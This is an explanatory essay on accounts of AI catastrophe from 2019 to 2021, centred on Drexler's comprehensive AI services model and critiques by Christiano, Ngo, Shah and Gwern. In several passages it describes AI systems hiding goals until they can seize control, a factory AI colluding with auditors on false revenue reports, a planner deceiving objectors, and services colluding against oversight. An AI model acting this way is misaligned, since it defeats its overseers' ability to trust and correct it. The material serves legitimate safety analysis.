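# AI services, many-agent and many-stakeholder accounts of AI risk, 2019 to 2021

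## The two pictures of AI catastrophe before 2019

Accounts of AI catastrophe describe how advanced artificial intelligence could kill most people or permanently end human control over the future. The early ones mostly concerned a single AI system that became more capable than its makers. Between 2019 and 2021, a small group of researchers wrote accounts in which many companies and governments run many advanced AI systems for many people. The best known were by the engineer Eric Drexler, the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger, and Paul Christiano, who works on getting AI systems to do what their users want. These researchers disagreed about a good deal, including whether the danger comes from the individual systems or from the way the systems interact.

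Their readers already had two scenarios in mind, one of a sudden takeover and one of a gradual spread.

### The sudden takeover

In the older scenario, one project builds an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks. AI research is one of those tasks, so the system can improve itself, and each improvement helps with the next. Within days or weeks it is far more capable than any human institution. Its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. It has worked out that they would switch it off if they knew this, so it cooperates until they can no longer stop it, then takes over.

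The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this scenario its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, though the book also has a chapter on worlds with several powerful actors. *Book Review* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, describes the book as a readable overview of what everyone in the field thought at the time, and the work that followed as denser, more mathematical and less public. That may be why the 2014 scenario persisted among people who did not follow the field closely. By March 2019 it was familiar enough for Christiano to call it the "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019).

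### The gradual spread

Christiano contributed most to the rival scenario. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, describes the version he kept hearing in conversation. In this version, sudden jumps in technology are rare, and one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. People should therefore expect something like the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth across many projects and advances spreading between them through trade and theft. The leader is only slightly ahead, and the others can band together against it. Kokotajlo had also heard Christiano say that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even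 this gradual picture would fit thirty years of industrial change into somewhere between four months and three years.

The slow scenario differs from the fast one mainly in the state of the world when AGI arrives. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Christiano wrote that he imagined people handling AGI in a world where everything was already going crazy, whereas his opponents imagined a world much like 2018 in which somebody was about to pull decisively ahead. In Christiano's world, people have lived with capable AI for some time and have presumably seen it fail, which is why the scenario has a hopeful reputation. In its summary of Christiano's 2019 post, the Alignment Newsletter, a regular digest of research in the field, wrote that anything that could cause an existential failure would probably cause a smaller failure first, and that people could learn from it. The newsletter added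 that researchers dispute both whether such "warning shots" would come and whether humanity would learn anything from them. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise reports that people generally treat the slow scenario as safer, but it concludes more cautiously that a slow takeoff is likelier to end well on the whole without being unambiguously safer.

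### Five terms

*Polarity* is the number of actors that hold decisive power once AI is advanced. A world with one such actor is unipolar and a world with several is multipolar. The Great Powers of 1910 are an example of multipolarity. Kokotajlo guesses that any one of them could have conquered all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in the way.

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. None of the powers of 1910 had one. Kokotajlo illustrates the idea by imagining Germany as it was in 1939 sent back to 1910 to fight the entire world of that year, with a lead of about thirty years of industrial progress. He puts the gap at about 400 points on the Elo scale, the chess rating system, where a 400-point lead means winning roughly nine times in ten. He adds that he is no historian and that the number is only a guess.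 An actor can have a decisive strategic advantage without using it to dominate. In Kokotajlo's example, a project with such a lead might help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects instead of seizing power.

*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or how quickly its effects on the world accelerate. Writers define fast and slow differently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in a note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days and slow if it took years or decades. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. A two-year takeoff is therefore slow for Cotton-Barratt and Ord but moderate for Bostrom, and this difference has contributed to some of the disputes about "slow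 takeoff".

Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. To double in four, it must grow by about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff in this sense would bring the fastest growth in world output anyone has lived through. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on sudden AI takeover, thought it most likely that growth would stay at about 5% a year until the moment AI killed everyone, with no four-year doubling beforehand.

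*Agentic deception* means that an AI system with goals of its own hides them from its overseers until it can act on them safely. In Yudkowsky's example, from the same exchange, an AI that could conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators does nothing, because it would get caught. A later system that is certain of complete concealment strikes. Until then, the operators see an AI that avoids whatever they dislike, and they are probably pleased with it. On the surface, a deceptive system that is biding its time looks the same as a well-behaved one.

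The term does not cover every AI that produces falsehoods. In Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), an automated factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that does not exist. The systems in the story are trained to make the results look good, and they file the false report because it does that, not as part of a hidden plan. Christiano describes a separate variant of the story in which an AI behaves well in training in order to gain power for some unrelated goal.

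*Intent alignment* comes from Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. His example is an AI that goes out to buy apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. This AI is mistaken but still aligned. An AI that knew about the oranges and bought apples anyway, for some purpose of its own, would not be aligned. Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise" and meant it to leave out the problem of working out what the right thing to do is. The definition also concerns only one AI and one operator, so it doesn't cover what an AI should do for two operators who want different things.

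### Why the answers came in bundles

Each of these terms concerns a separate question, but a reader who accepted one of the two scenarios had usually answered all the questions at once.

| Question | Sudden takeover | Gradual spread |
|---|---|---|
| How many actors hold decisive power? | One | Several |
| How fast is the takeoff? | Days to months | Years or decades |
| Does anyone gain a decisive strategic advantage? | Yes, the leading system | No, rivals keep one another in check |
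| Do AI systems hide their goals? | Yes, until they can win | Perhaps, but failures show up early |
| Are AI systems trying to do what their operators want? | No | Left open |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give reasons for the bundling. If takeoff is slow, the firm that builds the first AGI will probably license copies for various uses, and competitors will have time to catch up, so several actors end up with the technology. In a slow takeoff, researchers can also see what sort of AI they are dealing with, which could make their safety work several times more valuable. The public becomes worried, and the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. When many actors have AGI, the world is less exposed to any single failure, including a "treacherous turn", Bostrom's name for the moment when a system that has been cooperating stops doing so. The same reasoning leads to the opposite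 conclusions for a fast takeoff, because competitors have no time to copy the technology and the public has no time to become worried.

They also argued that people should try to bring about a slow takeoff, but that researchers should work on the fast one, because if it happened, little other safety work would get done in time. They thought the field was already following the advice about research. Some of the attention that researchers gave to a sudden takeover before 2019 was therefore a precaution, so it does not show that they all thought this outcome the most likely.

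These links are only probable, however. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote that a slow takeoff "seems more likely" to leave many actors in play, but one project might still win if the leading lab sold nothing and kept its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo put the chance at 30% or more that a single project would gain the ability to take over even in Christiano's accelerated Industrial Revolution. A few months later he decided that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, but that flaw does not rule out a single winner under slow progress. Fast progress could also leave several actors in play. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) presents a grid of slow and fast takeoffs against unipolar and multipolar ones, and tells stories for both multipolar boxes.

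Deception does not depend on speed either. Part of *What failure looks like* concerns AI systems that seek influence in an economy that already uses AI widely. They gain it by being useful and looking harmless, possibly for years. In Yudkowsky's 95% example, the technology improves smoothly, but the behaviour changes all at once, when concealment becomes complete. If he is right, years of steady progress could pass without a serious warning. The main comfort of the gradual scenario would then depend on an assumption about deception that has little to do with how fast AI improves. Christiano had a separate doubt about warnings that does not involve deception. He thought a society that is good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one.

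Intent alignment is also separate from the number of actors. If every AI tries to do exactly what its operator wants, there could still be one operator with a decisive lead or ten thousand in competition.

The questions are still related. Christiano wrote that with a fast enough takeoff his own expectations would look more like the stereotype, because AI would have less time to spread before the crisis. He thought the basic problems would stay the same but play out inside an AI lab instead of across the world. Readers of the texts from 2019 onward can easily mistake an argument that AI will arrive gradually, or be controlled by many parties, for an argument that it will not deceive anyone.

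### The main texts, 2019 to 2021

- **January 2019.** Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a growing pool of services. He had already presented the ideas in talks, among them EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018).
- **March 2019.** Christiano published *What failure looks like*, two short sketches of how AI could go wrong without a surprise attack by one system, on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion.
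- **May 2020.** Critch and Krueger released *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, known as ARCHES, a research agenda that they posted as a preprint.
- **December 2020.** Allan Dafoe, Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, released *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a preprint on how AI systems and people might cooperate better.
- **March 2021.** Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains his stories of automated companies that outgrow human control, on the forum LessWrong.
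- **April 2021.** Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* on the AI Alignment Forum. He had written it a few months before, and Critch's post reminded him to put it up.

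## Drexler's comprehensive AI services: general capability without a single agent

The sudden-takeover scenario depends on a machine that improves itself. Drexler argued that AI could improve just as quickly, and become superhuman at any task, without such a machine. His alternative is comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a growing pool of AI systems that do particular jobs for clients, including building new AI systems. He called the rival model the AGI agent, a single general system that rewrites itself and pursues goals in the world.

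Drexler assembled his report from documents he had shared online between December 2016 and November 2018, mostly in reply to discussions among AI safety researchers. It has forty short sections, several of which make the same argument from different sides. He drew his evidence from machine-learning papers of the preceding few years and from how engineers already build software, not from experiments or a formal model of his own.

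### Research tasks are human tasks

The model starts from two premises and a conclusion.

1. Advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every human task, a piece at a time.
2. Whatever parts of AI research nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Therefore advances in AI will let people automate and speed up every part of AI research, a piece at a time.

The argument is valid, so its success depends on the first premise, which Drexler doesn't defend. He takes it as a hypothesis that his readers already hold. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do all human work can reject the argument on that ground, but someone who fears a superhuman machine can't, because that machine would have to be able to do AI research too. The premises also leave open whether research will be among the first jobs that AI takes over or among the last, and Drexler intended the model to hold in both cases.

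Some of this automation already existed when Drexler wrote. By 2017 researchers had programs that tuned the settings of a training run, and others that used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) to find better training algorithms and neural-network designs. People still had to define the range of designs each program searched. Drexler expected them to keep doing so for some time, and to keep supplying the fundamental ideas. He thought partial automation would matter long before full automation did, because a tool that quickly tests human ideas also speeds up work on the next tool.

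The improvement then happens across the whole field. AI research consists of jobs such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better architectures and designing chips. These jobs depend on one another only loosely, and none requires a system that can do everything. A better chip lets researchers train larger networks, one of which may find a better training algorithm, which may in turn help to train a better chip designer. In this loop, AI helps to improve AI without any system improving itself. Drexler pointed out that the research community at the time already worked this way, with people in most of the roles.

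To improve itself, an AGI agent would need all the abilities required for AI research, because self-improvement is AI research. Putting those abilities in a single agent adds work without making them any simpler, since the builders must also integrate them tightly into one system that acts on its own. Drexler concluded that AI development can produce agents but doesn't require them.

Drexler also made an argument about timing. In the usual takeover story, the machine becomes good at AI development before it becomes good at seizing power. Its developers would therefore have a powerful tool for building AI before they had a dangerous agent, and weaker versions of the tool before that. Drexler thought they would naturally use such tools for ordinary development work. The argument relies on the same premise as Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, that a slightly worse system comes before a very good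 one. It also assumes that the interval between the tool and the agent is long enough for somebody to use the tool.

### What counts as a service

A system is a service if it delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Contributors to LessWrong's entry on the term contrast this with an AGI that carries out open-ended goals over an unlimited period. They count an agent as a service if its work is bounded, as with a program that learns to play a game in separate episodes, each with a definite end.

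The client may be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, the part that recognises pedestrians provides a service to the part that plans the car's movements. Drexler borrowed this way of thinking from software engineers, who decide what a component should do before working out how to make it do that. He thought people who worry about AI tend instead to imagine a powerful system and then ask how it will behave.

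Drexler also distinguished developing a service from using it. A translation program does not need to contain the machinery for building translation programs. Its developers can use enormous amounts of data and computing to build it, while each later use takes very little computing.

Pooled experience is another reason for the separation. If a company has *N* self-driving cars on the road, together they gather a given amount of driving experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need, and the training cost per car also falls to 1/*N*. If the company promptly corrects each new kind of error, any particular car has at most a 1/*N* chance of being the one that encounters it. Tesla was then making about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and Drexler thought that a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete with them.

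The finished product is a fixed program, so developers can test it before release and expect it to behave the same way afterward. This is useful for safety because tests of a system that keeps rewriting itself are weak evidence of how it will behave later.

Drexler argued that people tend to overlook the possibility of separating an AI system's learning from its performance because the two go together in humans. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. He imagined an expert who takes a drug that stops new long-term memories from forming. The expert could still solve hard problems, and we would still call that intelligence. An AI system can always work this way, with the learning done elsewhere. But this separation is a design choice, and Drexler acknowledged that developers could instead build one system that learns as it acts.

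### How the pool becomes general

No service in the pool can do everything, but Drexler argued that the pool as a whole can be generally intelligent. He understood general intelligence as an open-ended ability to acquire new abilities, and a pool has that ability if one of its services is developing new services. His slogan for this was that the C in CAIS does the work of the G in AGI (Drexler 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January workshop in Puerto Rico).

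Suppose a client asks for something that no existing service can do. One system interprets the request and another asks clarifying questions. Others propose designs, build them and test them. Once the service is running, more systems monitor it, collect complaints and produce upgrades. Each step is a bounded job. Development services are built by other development services, so there seems to be a regress, which Drexler called "loopy, not infinite".

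He gave a more technical account of how a request might find the right service. Deep-learning systems represent images, sentences and products as vectors, that is, long lists of numbers. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Drexler proposed representing tasks and services as vectors in one high-dimensional space. Two random vectors in such a space almost always have a cosine near 0, so a clearly higher value means that the things they represent are related. Each service covers a region of tasks, like a tile on a floor, and a request goes to the nearest service.

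When no existing service covers a request, a second layer of systems trains a new one. This is slow and resource-intensive the first time, but similar requests afterwards take few resources. A third layer, slower and more resource-intensive still, searches for new architectures, training methods and data.

Parts of this existed in 2018. Researchers had an algorithm that could find the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions. That is reasonable evidence that the matching can work at a large scale, but much weaker evidence for the second and third layers, because choosing a product for a shopper is far easier than building an AI system to order. Drexler thought the tiles would be a useful way of thinking even if engineers used some other technique.

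### Translation: wide knowledge, narrow job

Translation is Drexler's main example of a service that could be superhuman and safe. A perfect translator would need to know chemistry to translate a chemistry textbook well, and to understand people's motives, jokes and sports to translate a novel. Psychology, philosophy, history, geophysics and engineering would all help. But however much the system knows, its task is still to translate a given piece of text, and the task ends when the translation is done.

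Drexler used the example of a translation system to answer Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence. Bostrom argued that for a wide range of final goals, an agent does better if it preserves itself, keeps its goals intact, becomes smarter, develops better technology and acquires resources. An agent with almost any goal might therefore come into conflict with people. Drexler accepted this for goals that concern the indefinite future. But a system whose only goal is to translate a given sentence gains nothing from acquiring a power station, and trying to acquire one would slow the translation. Drexler also drew on Bostrom's thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. If so, a very intelligent system can have a small, bounded goal.

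A goal can be unbounded even when its subject is narrow. Drexler recalled the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. Chess is about as narrow as a subject can be, but "best possible" sets no limit on effort. The same would be true of a system told to produce the best possible translation at any cost. The translator is therefore harmless mainly because its time and resources are limited, and much less because its subject is narrow.

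This also explains why he did not regard stronger optimisation as dangerous in itself. If developers penalise a system for the computing it uses, optimising it harder removes whatever does not serve the task. The well-optimised parts of an AI development system would therefore have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He compared this to engineering a racing car, which gets worse at carrying passengers as it gets better at racing.

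The training data, scoring and resource limits implicitly defined the task of translation, so developers could build a translation system without writing down a formal definition. Drexler took this as a sign that developers can align a system with a particular task without first stating human values precisely.

Drexler's evidence from translation systems now seems to count both for and against his view. Google had trained one system on twelve language pairs, and it did nearly as well as the best single-pair systems with about 278 million parameters, no more than one of them used. A later translation system had 137 billion parameters, divided among thousands of small "expert" networks that developed specialities nobody had assigned. Drexler drew attention to this specialisation, but in both cases a single trained system did work that might have been divided among many separate ones.

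*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took up this weakness more than four years after the report. The post still agreed with many parts of the model, perhaps even the core, but said Drexler had neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had given its author the impression of an economy in which developers train a new model from scratch for every task, though the post acknowledged that Drexler may not have meant this.

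The criticism fits a good part of what Drexler wrote. He found it hard to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. He also wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. That claim supported one of his safety arguments, that a service will lack the abilities to cause trouble outside its job. A translator adapted from a general model may have many such abilities. Its safety then depends on the limits people place on its task, running time and access to the world.

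The rest of Drexler's model has held up better. A foundation model that does one job for one client and then stops still fits the definition of a service, though one that covers a very wide range of tasks. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler's restatement, adds large language models and keeps the central idea that general intelligence can be a property of a flexible system of services.

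### Many rational systems need not make one agent

Many researchers had assumed that a collection of very capable, rational AI systems would amount to one agent with goals of its own. Drexler thought the case for this was extraordinarily weak.

Part of the case rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain conditions of consistency, then there is a function *u*, which gives each outcome a number, such that the agent always chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value:

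EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*)

Here the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. Drexler argued that the theorem does not show that any sufficiently rational system must be pursuing some grand goal, because its conditions are very easy to meet. A system that never does anything meets them, as does one that is indifferent between all outcomes. So does a system that acts only once, because inconsistency requires at least two choices. The translator also meets them, as a fixed function from text to text. Meeting the conditions therefore does not establish whether a system has any preferences about the state of the world.

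Putting rational systems together does not create such preferences either. There is no standard way to add up different agents' utilities, and game theory has many cases in which rational agents jointly produce a result that none of them likes. In the best known, the prisoner's dilemma, two agents might each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both push ahead, while an agent that pushes ahead alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each does better by pushing ahead whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each. A single agent that valued both payoffs would have chosen 3 and 3. The result is not Pareto optimal, because another available result is better for someone and worse for nobody.

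The systems' failure to cooperate can be very useful to a client. One system proposes a plan, and a second, which succeeds by finding faults, criticises it. A client who distrusts an answer can take the question to a competing system. Drexler considered this the most basic objection to treating the pool of systems as one agent, because doing so assumes that the client can only consult the whole pool, when the client can choose which systems to consult. The safeguard would fail if the systems colluded, but he thought designers could readily prevent collusion.

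The argument shows that a pool of services need not behave like an agent, but it still could. Drexler acknowledged that people could combine services into any agent they liked, and that evolution had produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors without anyone intending it.

He also granted that the pool of services as a whole would drift towards the goals on Bostrom's list. Useful systems stay in operation, competition improves the technology, and providers who sell good services acquire resources. He called these tendencies tropisms, biologists' word for the way a plant grows towards light, and compared them to tendencies of the world economy. An economy can have such tendencies without making plans, though it may be helpful to speak figuratively of its "will". The distinction between drifting and planning matters a good deal if the danger is a cunning opponent, but less if the drift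 itself would harm people.

### A fast takeoff without a self-improving machine

Readers may take a model with many systems and gradual automation for a prediction of slow progress. Drexler made no such prediction. He expected the feedback loops to tighten as more research tasks became automatic, and he saw no obvious limit to the resulting pace. His claim that self-improving agents have no natural role in AI research was supposed to hold even if progress became explosively fast. The comparison of the two models in Drexler's slides includes these contrasts:

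| | AGI agent | AI services |
|---|---|---|
| Usual form | Distinct agents | Networked services |
| Default goals | Resources and autonomy | Completing the task |
| How AI improves AI | An agent improves itself | Automated AI research |
| Effect of stronger optimisation | More power and generality | More focus and effectiveness |
| Takeoff | Autonomous and abrupt | Managed, potentially swift |
| Developers' experience | Unprecedented and novel | Extensive and incremental |

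Drexler also thought that hardware would not slow progress. A machine that could do 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second cost about $150,000 in 2017. He compared what such machines could do in vision, speech recognition and translation with what the corresponding parts of the brain do, and estimated that the machines might already exceed the brain's basic capacity, perhaps by a wide margin. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a few narrow tasks to the whole brain. If it is right, what is missing is software, which people can copy as soon as it exists.

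Competitors in such a race have a reason to cut people out of the process, because human work limits how fast it can run. If people account for a tenth of the time a research cycle takes, even infinitely fast machines could make the cycle only ten times faster, since the human work would take as long as before.

Drexler answered that people can supervise research without carrying out its steps themselves. He distinguished three roles. People who *participate* carry out a step of the research and may delay it. Those who *guide* set objectives and judge results. Those who *monitor* watch the flow of information and the use of resources, and intervene if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring can happen alongside the work, so they need not slow it.

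He also distinguished basic research from applications. Better algorithms and training methods have no effect on the world until someone builds a product with them, so he thought basic research could safely proceed at full speed. In applications, he regarded human involvement as part of the product, since developers have to find out what people want before they can supply it.

Drexler's claim that oversight need not slow research is persuasive about guidance, but less so about monitoring. To avoid causing delays, a monitor must either understand the research as fast as machines produce it or rely on other machines to do so, and every intervention takes time. Drexler mentioned AI tools that could help with supervision, but he left what monitors should look for, and how they should respond, outside the scope of his discussion. He therefore did not address what would be the hardest part of supporting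 his claim.

### Who ends up with the power

The model also leaves open how many actors hold power, since the research tasks would be the same whether many groups automated them or one group dominated. AI research in 2019 took place in many independent companies and universities, and Drexler thought that automated research could stay just as dispersed. But he also described how a group with better tools than its rivals could keep them to itself and use them to build still better ones, so that steeply accelerating progress could turn a modest lead into a very large one.

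Drexler did not say which outcome he preferred. Concentration makes central control possible, while dividing complementary abilities among several institutions could make them depend on one another and let each see what the others are doing.

Elsewhere in the report, Drexler wrote that he could hardly imagine one AI system more capable than the rest of the world. A single group could still become dominant under CAIS, because one company could own most of the world's AI services even if none of them was especially powerful.

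The number of strong actors also affects what AI can do to the rest of the world. Bostrom had described "superpowers" in six areas: intelligence amplification, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology development and economic production. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its ability in one of these areas substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time.

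Drexler thought that readers were confusing a superpower with mere ability, and he introduced the word "supercapability" for an ability that is enormous by present standards. An AI system that could find software flaws a thousand times faster than any human expert of 2019 would have a supercapability, but it would not have a superpower if defenders had equally good systems and had already fixed the flaws. Superintelligence brings supercapabilities, but a superpower also requires a situation in which nobody else can match them. People can influence whether such a situation arises.

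Drexler then described a four-part programme that a world with superhuman services might use to protect itself against superhuman agents that do not share human values.

1. AI systems hold design competitions in which a "red team" invents attacks and a "blue team" invents defences. The simulations favour the attackers in the kinds of weapon they may try, and give the defenders far larger resources.
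2. Security services put the winning defences in place before any dangerous agent exists.
3. Surveillance sets an upper limit on the physical threat that any untrusted actor could pose.
4. The security services keep enough resources in use to block threats up to that limit, with a margin to spare.

The defenders' advantage comes from starting early and without opposition. They don't have to be cleverer than the agent they are guarding against, and nobody has to work out how to give an AI the right values. Drexler contrasted this with a plan then familiar among safety researchers, in which a single AI with good values takes control of the world. He thought it impossible to define human values in a way that people would generally accept, or to build a system that they would trust with that control. The attempt would also likely provoke powerful opponents to strike first.

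The difficulty with Drexler's own plan is political. A security service with far more resources than any challenger has something close to a decisive strategic advantage, and whoever controls the service gets that advantage. Drexler wanted the service to be impartial and limited to physical security. He explicitly set aside how governments with conflicting interests would agree on it, and he acknowledged that it would raise deep problems about constitutional order. The plan is also in tension with his views on speed, because the defences have to be ready before the first dangerous agent appears, and faster research leaves less time to prepare them.

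### The risks Drexler conceded

One of the forty sections is titled "The AI-services model brings ample risks", and most of those risks come from people. People could use powerful services for bad purposes as well as good ones. Drexler hoped AI would also help detect and stop offenders, but he gave no reason to think defenders would keep ahead. Even services with a legitimate purpose can threaten other people's jobs, privacy or military security. He described the resulting disputes as political, since both sides may have legitimate interests.

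Drexler worried especially about services that harm the people who enjoy them. AI systems already made games more addictive and tuned messages to appeal to readers, whether or not the messages were true. The chatbot XiaoIce's training objectives included forming emotionally supportive relationships with users and making conversations as long as possible. Competition makes this worse, because if developers succeed by attracting demand, the most appealing advice will often beat the most useful. Drexler suggested that an adviser could avoid manipulation if its developers scored its advice by how well things would go assuming the client took it, since persuading the client would then not raise the score. But he admitted that the market might favour manipulative advisers.

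The next risk is that someone builds an AGI agent on purpose. Drexler had argued that such agents would add little of practical value, but services that can build anything can also build AGI agents, and would make doing so easier. Many people have dreamed of AGI for its own sake, and he thought it likely that someone would build it unless others actively prevented them. He had shown only that nobody needs a self-improving agent to have superhuman AI, and several people could still build one. He hoped that by then the world would have superhuman services to help contain such an agent.

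An agent might also emerge unintentionally if services that call on one another together behaved in ways nobody designed, such as persistently pursuing a goal. Drexler saw no sharp line between agents and other systems, so he could not offer a simple rule for keeping systems from becoming agents. He recommended that some researchers study how to design stable and transparent systems, while others continue to study agents to learn to recognise the warning signs. He expected harmful interactions among services to be common, and thought researchers would become familiar with them while they were still small. He noted that small aircraft had crashed before large ones did. Experience with small failures helps prevent large ones only if the two are similar.

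In his slides, Drexler describes the comprehensive AI services model as "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He argues that AI developers already build task-focused systems and have good practical reasons to continue, but he also urges them to do so deliberately, because they could stop.

The hardest case for Drexler was a reinforcement-learning system with full access to the internet, including other AI services, and the single objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's shares would fall, then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. The system could cause a disaster by pursuing the objective its owners gave it, even if no one wanted a disaster and it had no hidden goals. Drexler wrote that highly adaptive systems with open-ended aims of this kind present "particularly difficult problems", and he left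 them for others to solve.

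## Whether services stay services: agents, competition and collusion

The money-moving system that Drexler left for others to deal with would endanger the public, but many people would want to own one. This is a problem for the services model, which is safe only as long as people keep building services. Drexler thought they would have little reason to stop. In his view, AGI agents offer buyers nothing that services can't, competition doesn't force people to give up their most important decisions, and AI systems that check one another's work are unlikely to collude.

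### What an agent adds

Drexler considered two reasons why people might build AGI agents regardless of the danger. Self-improving AI might produce them almost unavoidably, or they might be too useful to resist. He answered the first with his account of automated research. He answered the second by arguing that buyers want results, such as a theorem with a proof, a spacecraft design or a disarmed opponent. Military and economic competition create demand for these results, but not for any particular kind of machine.

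He also thought building services was better engineering, since developers can test a component such as a vision system by itself and reuse it in another product. He expected that building an AGI agent would take conceptual breakthroughs, while services would grow out of the automation already under way.

Part of this argument is true by definition, because comprehensive services cover every task, including coordinating other services behind a single interface. According to Drexler, anyone who claims that an AGI agent could do more has either misunderstood the model or rejected it as infeasible or incoherent. An agent therefore can't outcompete services by doing things they can't, but it could still do so on cost, speed or convenience, and Drexler's critics concentrated on those.

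In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed that services would replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI, but he doubted that the arrangement would last. He argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example was writing his own comments. As he wrote, he kept in mind and revised an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that he had formed from conversations and reading. He couldn't see how one service would do the understanding and another the writing. He had no objection to an AGI made of modules. But if people have to specify the modules, or even understand how they connect, he expected the result to lose to a system that learns its own internal structure. If people don't have to understand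 the modules, then each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and a collection of such services could be unsafe in all the usual ways.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the report in 2019, made a similar objection based on the recent history of machine learning. End-to-end training, in which developers train one network to do a whole job from raw input to final output instead of building parts and connecting them, had already beaten more structured methods in computer vision and language processing. Shah expected services to come first because they need less computing power, and single systems to outperform them later. In 2021 he restated this view more carefully, saying that at any given time people would use structured combinations for the hardest tasks. As data, computing and model size grew, single systems would take over those tasks, and people would use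 combinations for still harder ones.

Drexler told Shah that a unified agent only seems more efficient because its mechanism is hidden in an opaque box. Whatever connects one ability to another inside the agent could presumably connect separate services just as well. He also expected few direct links between fields such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, so most services would gain little from merging. Shah granted that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but thought that close integration would make services opaque too, and so remove the safety advantages Drexler claimed for them.

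The two also discussed what happens when somebody connects services that are each harmless. Shah imagined a planner that thinks for an hour and returns a plan, and an executor that carries out the next step of whatever plan it receives. Both are bounded, so both are services, but together they can attempt almost any long task. Another reader objected that a planner asked to cure cancer might return a plan that involves deceiving the people who would object, and that the one-hour limit would not prevent this. Shah agreed that the dangerous subgoals would reappear in the plan, but he thought they would be easier to deal with there, since a person or another AI system could inspect the plan before anyone carried it out. That is a real advantage, but the inspection delays the owner's task.

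Ngo had a related worry about the service that coordinates the others. To assign them work on arbitrary tasks, it would need broad knowledge of the world, superhuman planning ability and perhaps unlimited time to carry out its plans, which would make it close to the AGI agent. He guessed that Drexler would divide this service into bounded ones too, in which case they disagreed only about how well the divided version would compete.

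### The step from tool to agent

An older debate had raised some of the same questions. Holden Karnofsky, then best known for evaluating charities, had proposed that advanced AI should work like Google Maps. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data it has, and shows the user that action and its likely effects. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky found it reassuring that programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in nearly all modern software, but this also makes it easy to turn a good tool into an agent.

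Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that people would turn tool AIs into agents. He wrote that people want "a money pump spitting cash at us" rather than advice about which stock to buy for a few microseconds, and want to arrive without driving rather than be given directions. He thought law, custom and fear of disaster might delay the change, but the pressure to make it would always exist.

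Gwern's other argument was that agents would also think better. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question, and which experiment to run next. A clinical trial that adapts to early results, for example, can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed design would need. Gwern added a short proof. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, which makes it a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. It also leaves out what the agent costs to build and how safe it is, and Drexler's case for services relied on both.

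This essay's argument applies only partly to Drexler, because his definition of a service allows it to act in the world. Under that definition, a program that designs its own experiments is a service if its task is limited. The essay differs from Drexler on whether those limits will last once an owner can gain by loosening them.

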